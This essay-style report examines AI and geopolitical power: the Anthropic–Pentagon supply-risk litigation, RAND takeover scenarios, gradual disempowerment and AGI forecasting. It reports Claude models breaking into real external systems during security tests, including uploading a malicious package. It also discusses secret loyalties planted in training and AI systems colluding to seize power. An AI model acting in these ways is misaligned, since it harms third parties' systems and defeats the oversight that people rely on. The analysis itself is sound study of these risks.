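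Anthropic still refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label. The Pentagon kept negotiating anyway, and on 4 March a senior official wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had applied the label under two different laws.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the labels two to one, a month after the California court rejected the other. The table compares the rulings.

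| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Anthropic's influence over Claude | It cannot change a model that the military is already using | It builds in restrictions that have stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
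| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No | Yes |

The rulings concern different laws, so they do not contradict each other on every point. Their accounts of Anthropic's influence can also both be true. Once the military has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, even in the middle of a war. But Anthropic has already influenced what Claude will do by training it, and a developer could also create a secret loyalty during training.

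The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted. That concession helps Anthropic, but if nobody can fully inspect these models, the military faces the same problem with every supplier. The court noted that the military and outside cloud companies test each model before use, and that the government had not explained why such tests would miss a hidden bias. The example of the dormant signal suggests one possible explanation, although the government had no evidence of such a signal in Claude.

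The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could weaken a safeguard against coups. Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules on what their AI may do, but the court accepted a developer's built-in restrictions as support for calling that developer a security risk. If the ruling stands, companies whose models might refuse an order could lose military contracts to companies with more obedient models. Those models would help a leader who intended to break the law as much as they would help a lawful government at war.

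The government also has a strong argument. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a general cannot plan an operation around a tool that may refuse to work. Amodei himself wrote that the military, "not private companies, makes military decisions". A company that could decide which wars its AI was used in would also hold a worrying amount of power.

At a hearing in May, two of the judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The third, Karen Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026) and later dissented. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors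 (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal against the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

Neither side could simply impose its will. Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, but Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. The government could do Anthropic great harm but still wanted its technology. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency began using the company's new Mythos model in April. American companies' lead in AI therefore doesn't automatically give the American government the same advantage.

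The case also shows human helpers acting as a check. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief in a personal capacity to support it, as did a group of retired senior officers. People like these could object to a plot inside their own organisations, but a loyal AI workforce would replace them.

### Could AI systems take power themselves?

In RAND's scenario The AGI Coup, neither a government nor a company holds power. Pavel and colleagues base the scenario on four assumptions, and events in 2026 are more relevant to some of these than to others.

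They assume first that capable AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Besides the experiments in which AI learned unintended goals, they cite theoretical work suggesting that many kinds of autonomous agent would seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added evidence from outside the laboratory. It described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that everything was simulated, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

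Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The incidents are good evidence that a capable model can do harm its developer did not intend. They are weak evidence that models seek power for themselves, because people gave them the tasks.

The scenario also requires human oversight and technical safeguards to fail. Pavel and colleagues note that people are most likely to defer to a machine when they have to decide quickly or cannot easily check its judgement, and both are common in war. In the coin-toss experiment, even people trained in data analysis followed most of an AI agent's recommendations, which researchers had picked at random. Companies also plan to use AI to design and supervise more advanced AI, so errors could build up. If each generation has a 5% chance of passing a serious,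 unnoticed flaw to the next, the chance that ten generations in a row avoid this is about 60%.

The evidence for the other two assumptions has hardly improved. One is that AI systems would work together against humans, probably in secret, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The other is that they could then overthrow governments. Breaking into a company's computers during a test is little evidence that AI could defeat an army, and military coups by humans are a poor guide to what AI could do.

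However, a state could lose much of its advantage even without a takeover. Suppose an AI agent testing a country's cyber defences breaks into a rival's power grid because it has misjudged which network it is in. The rival would see an attack and might retaliate before anyone could explain the mistake. Countries that tried to get ahead by giving AI the most freedom would run this risk most often.

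### Losing influence by handing over decisions

Pavel and colleagues add that people might voluntarily hand authority to AI because it is more efficient, though they call this possibility highly speculative. It would not require a plot or cooperation between AI systems, which are two of the least certain steps in The AGI Coup.

Suppose a pensions ministry uses AI to draft its decisions and has officials check them. The AI is nearly always right, so the officials begin to approve its drafts without reading them closely. Ministries that insist on careful checks are slower and cost more, so they come under pressure to stop. Ten years later, officials still have the legal right to overrule the AI, but few know enough about making the decisions themselves to do it well.

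*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, named this process and applied the idea to whole societies. It argues that states, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human work and cooperation. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a practical reason to listen to them, and that reason weakens if AI produces most of the wealth and does most of the fighting. Competition makes the process hard to resist, because a country that keeps people in charge of decisions may fall behind one that lets AI make them faster.

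Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many of them pay little attention to their citizens. But Norway has been rich in oil for decades and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Pensioners are another counterexample, since they no longer work but are among the voters politicians in many democracies are most reluctant to offend.

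These examples suggest that legal rights can preserve people's influence after their work is no longer needed. They are not conclusive, because pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work. No country has tried to maintain a democracy when the state hardly needed its citizens. If it can be done, a country would do best to strengthen those rights early, while its citizens still have bargaining power.

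### Too strong a state, or too weak

Governments could change a great deal even if people stay in charge. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats nine in ten skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. They build on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor", where the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AGI could push a country out of this corridor, towards either a "despotic Leviathan" that controls everyone or an "absent Leviathan" that can no longer govern.

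The argument covers individual decisions, organisations and democracy, and a tax office can illustrate all three. Today an inspector might give a shopkeeper extra time after a flood, or refuse an order to harass a critic of the government. If AI makes these decisions, it may apply the rules more evenly, but no inspector would be there to grant the extra time or refuse the order. Within the organisation, influence would move from thousands of inspectors to the few people who design the system. At the level of democracy, AI could help officials understand 100,000 complaints about a new tax, but it could also fabricate that many from people who do not exist.

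The same technology would weaken the state if others used it better. Companies with AGI might find tax loopholes faster than the tax office could close them. If private firms also offered better security and settled disputes faster than the courts, citizens might see less reason to obey or pay for a government. Bullock and colleagues expect this risk to grow if AGI spreads rapidly outside the state, so spreading AI widely to prevent despotism could help make the state too weak to govern.

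AI does not automatically make a state more capable. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist. The tax department still responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings. Businesses have been similarly slow to adopt AI. A sudden change in either direction is less likely while governments still rely on their existing procedures.

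A state could also be too strong in some respects and too weak in others. The American government banned a leading AI company from its systems within days, yet it depended on such companies for its most advanced technology. Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, tools that protect privacy, rules that adapt as AI changes, and institutions in which humans keep meaningful oversight. Such oversight would be hard to maintain, as the pensions ministry example shows, because officials can lose control of decisions that are formally still theirs.

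### Would AI tell autocrats the truth?

Autocracies might seem to gain more from AI than democracies, because they can use it for surveillance with fewer legal limits. Pavel and colleagues add that AI could give an autocrat the honest advice that frightened subordinates withhold. This is plausible because an AI adviser has no career to protect and could compare officials' reports with independent evidence. If a governor exaggerated the harvest, for example, satellite images of the fields might reveal it.

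Even an honest AI adviser gives bad advice if its information is false. During China's Great Leap Forward in the late 1950s, local officials reported enormous harvests, and the state took grain that villages needed to survive. An AI that had only those reports would have recommended much the same policy. Satellites can help check harvest reports, but they can't show what people think of the government. People who know that AI is reading their messages have even more reason to hide their opinions, so better surveillance could leave the ruler with worse information about discontent.

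Training creates another difficulty, because the engineers who decide which answers to reward in an autocracy may be as afraid of the ruler as the officials are. A model trained never to mention protests to the public will not be much use for predicting them. The ruler could order an uncensored private version, but its training data would still come largely from a society where people avoid writing down dangerous opinions.

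An autocrat also has to worry that the AI might be secretly loyal to someone else. Replacing generals with AI would remove some of the people most likely to organise a coup, but it would make the ruler dependent on whoever built and maintained the AI. Democracies have this problem too, but a ruler who has silenced courts, journalists and rival politicians has fewer independent people to uncover a secret loyalty.

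Rulers also don't always act on accurate information when they get it. In 1941, Stalin received repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union, some from his own spies, and dismissed them as deception. An AI adviser might have presented the evidence more convincingly, but a ruler who suspects everyone of plotting could easily suspect the AI too, and order engineers to build one that agrees with him.

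## How much should anyone rely on these scenarios?

Even a well-reasoned scenario shows only what would have to be true for one country to dominate the world, not whether it is true. A government preparing for these futures would want to know how likely each one is, and the scenarios provide no evidence of that.

The scenarios can still be useful. For example, American officials could draw up the list of vulnerable systems that participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency found lacking, even if they disagree about whether the chance of such an attack is 20% or 0.2%.

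### Why a good scenario can mislead

Forecasts of AGI change quickly and depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for RAND. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2060. In the 2023 survey, it was 2047. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would fully automate human labour, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later. The labour question also covers adoption, which explains some of the gap, but 69 years seems too long for adopting machines that already do everything better.

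Rewording a question about when AI will reach a given milestone can shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years. The RAND review, which language models mostly drafted and its human authors checked and revised, describes high-level machine intelligence both as outperforming humans at every task and as doing most jobs as well as a typical person. A scenario that dates AGI to 2027 and one that dates it to 2047 may therefore mean different things by AGI.

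Many forecasters know one another and read the same evidence, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were somewhat encouraged that three methods gave similar dates for the automation of programming. But Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs to all three, partly by deferring to colleagues, and the team acknowledged that existing views might have biased its choices.

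Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would break off relations. The second group gave higher figures, even though relations could also break down without an invasion. Similarly, China stealing Agent-2 in February 2027 is easier to picture than China obtaining some American model at some point, but it is much less likely.

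Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. The industry then planned around the trend until it became, in Moore's words, "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts could work similarly, since a prediction that AGI is near attracts money and talent. A story in which the first country to build AGI rules the world could give a rival government a reason to race.

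A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. The AI 2027 forecasters now want AI companies to pause or slow down. Since August, their forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments slowed it down, nobody could tell whether the forecasts had been right.

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because by most definitions it has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

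Short-term forecasts are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that survey participants expected the best score on a programming test to reach 88%, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that one of its author's January predictions, on the length of software tasks AI could complete, was clearly too conservative by early March. Forecasters who make errors this large within a year will probably make larger ones over a decade.

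### Five assumptions at 70% each

Most scenarios need several things to be true at once. The "dominance" doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe depends on roughly five:

- Someone builds superintelligence within the next few years.
- AI then speeds up its own development so much that rivals cannot catch up.
- The builder keeps control of the system.
- The system produces weapons that can overcome any rival's defences.
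- The builder uses those weapons, or the threat of them, to stop all other AI programmes.

If someone gives each of the five assumptions a 70% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A person can therefore find every step of a scenario likely and still have good reason to doubt its outcome.

However, the assumptions may be correlated. For example, there might be a 50% chance that AI turns out to be extremely powerful, and each assumption might have a 90% chance of being true if it does and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Each assumption would still have a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold would rise to 31%. Correlation can also lower that chance. An AI that could defeat any army might be especially hard to control, and if the chance of control were only 40% given the other four assumptions, the chance that all five hold would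 be about 10%.

Another reply is that a country could become dominant in several ways, such as economic growth, a wonder weapon or influence over what people believe. If three independent routes each have a 16.8% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.168)³, or 42%. Refuting one scenario therefore doesn't show that dominance is unlikely. But the routes probably share some steps. If all three need superintelligence to arrive and its builder to control it, and their other steps are independent, the chance falls to 35%.

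The result also depends on how many steps someone divides the story into. Ten steps at 70% each give less than 3%, so a sceptic can make almost any future look absurd by adding steps. The calculation is best used to check whether a person's confidence in an ending fits their confidence in the steps.

### How "AI 2027" has held up

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is one of the few scenarios with enough dates and numbers to check. Scott Alexander described it on Astral Codex Ten as roughly an 80th-percentile-fast scenario, which means that actual progress had about a four-in-five chance of being slower. Somewhat slower progress would therefore not count against the team's forecasts.

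*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), published in February, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, a milestone that the scenario reaches 21 months after publication would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened | Result |
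|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a programming test by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% | Late |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value by October | Late |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion | Slightly early |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months | Wrong |
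| China's models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | The gap was about seven months | About right |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026 | The group had seen no sign of this by August | Not so far |
| The public pays more attention to AI | The survey the group had chosen showed no increase | Not so far |
| AI speeds up AI research | Behind schedule in February, five months ahead in November | Late, then early |

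Independent reviewers have been somewhat more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September. That is true for some tests, but no model had reached 85% on the programming test in the table by the end of the year.

In April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) counted 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Another 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. Excluding those 22 raises the figure to 87%, but only 14 of the 53 were confirmed.

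The last row of the table is the most important, because AI-driven research turns a small lead into a large one in the scenario. It is also the hardest to measure. The February result was poor mainly because the group decided it had overestimated AI's contribution at the start of 2025. The good result in November depends on METR's estimate for a single company, Anthropic. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, the scenario's timing would be in doubt again.

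The political predictions have done worse than the technical ones. The group said its biggest error was its prediction about public attention, though it suspects it picked a poor measure, since AI seems to matter much more to people than it did a year earlier. China has not mobilised as predicted, which is a more serious problem for claims about national power. In the story, fear of China is the main reason American leaders refuse to slow down, and that fear is harder to justify if Beijing is not racing. The group admits it has no special expertise on China.

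Most of the claims about persuasion can't be checked yet, because the scenario sets them in mid-2027 or later. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is easier to judge because it dates from 2021. Alexander thought it had turned out to be a reasonable, if garbled, history of the next four years. But Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

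Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays have a similar record. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong and four still open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. This error matters for the essays' geopolitical argument because free models help other countries keep up.

### What experts expected in late 2026

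Several well-known forecasters moved their dates forward in November, many of them in response to METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all office work before 2028.

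In 2014, Paul Christiano doubted that AI would give anyone a decisive advantage without a very fast jump in capability. He now sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026) collects these changes of mind in *Quickly, There’s No Time* and notes that many sceptics remain. Croxton’s (2026) news report, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, also features experts who think superintelligence could arrive as soon as next year. Changes of mind are more newsworthy than unchanged views, so coverage like this probably overstates how far opinion has moved.

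Broader groups have also changed their forecasts, though less sharply. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI, defined more loosely than in most forecasts, fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that a panel of specialists and people with strong forecasting records raised its expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

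Sarma and colleagues describe researchers who think today's methods will hit fundamental limits, which could delay AGI until the 2050s or later. Kapoor and colleagues disagree with the fastest forecasters more about how quickly society will change than about AI's progress.

Even close colleagues can differ by decades. In August, the three forecasters who wrote the *Q2.5* update estimated when the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding:

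| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Individual forecasts are unstable too. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the median came forward by about two years within 2026.

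The November forecasts also deserve some caution. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the pace that METR's figures imply. The team kept the model and discarded the simulated futures that did not match those figures, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The model had just failed badly, and the team could not establish why, so it is a weak guide to the next year. However, it had predicted too little progress, so its failure does not support forecasts of AGI in the 2050s.

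### Planning without agreed probabilities

Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for AGI the way armed forces plan for an attack on Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. A government could set up ways to track the progress of advanced models and hire people who can test them. Both would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050.

This can work because a cheap precaution is worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if a scenario came true. It is worth buying if the scenario has more than a 1% chance, so someone who thinks the chance is 5% and someone who thinks it is 50% should both support it. If the measure cost $30 billion, the threshold would be 30% and they would disagree.

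Sarma and colleagues also give reasons against preparing mainly for the earliest dates. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones, and hasty rules could favour big companies over small ones. People can justify almost any amount of spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. If the shortest forecasts are right, many preparations would not be ready in time, which is a reason to start with the quickest.

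The approach helps least with the largest decisions, such as whether to race to AGI or pause. A country cannot do both, and participants in RAND's Two Moonshots chose between such policies based on whether they expected a first-mover advantage. Leaders facing that choice will have to judge how likely the scenarios are.

### Signs that would raise or lower confidence

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink longer timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. They advise against tying automatic responses to such thresholds, because people dispute what a milestone means once AI reaches it. For example, AI has already passed professional exams without any dramatic change in policy. The signs below bear on the main assumptions in these scenarios.

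| Assumption | More confidence if... | Less confidence if... |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up its own development | Outside evaluators find the pace still rising at several companies | The pace settles at about twice the old rate, or only one company reports a speed-up |
| A short lead becomes a long one | The best models pull more than a year ahead of those anyone can download | The gap stays at six or seven months, or shrinks |
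| AI makes one economy outgrow the rest | The leading country's growth rises far above that of other rich countries | Growth stays ordinary, or rises everywhere at once |
| AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent | Nuclear powers urgently change how they hide and command their weapons | Tests keep showing that submarines can avoid the best detection systems |
| Developers control their systems | Auditors reliably find hidden loyalties that other researchers have planted | Models more often break out of tests or conceal what they have done |
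| AI can covertly steer a population | Long field experiments find large, lasting effects from hidden persuasion | Repeats of the basic income experiment with stronger models still find small effects |

Some of these signs would be hard for the public to see. A navy that learned to find enemy submarines would keep quiet about it, and so would a government whose covert campaign had worked. A lack of news is therefore weaker evidence on the assumptions about submarines and covert campaigns than on those about growth or the gap between models, which outsiders can measure.

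The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will provide an early test. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to two forecasters, one who puts the chance at 60% and another at 10%. If 2027 ends without such a system, the observer should reduce the weight on the first forecaster from 50% to 31%. If the system arrives, the weight should rise to 86%. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI down before then, the result will be of little use for judging either forecaster.
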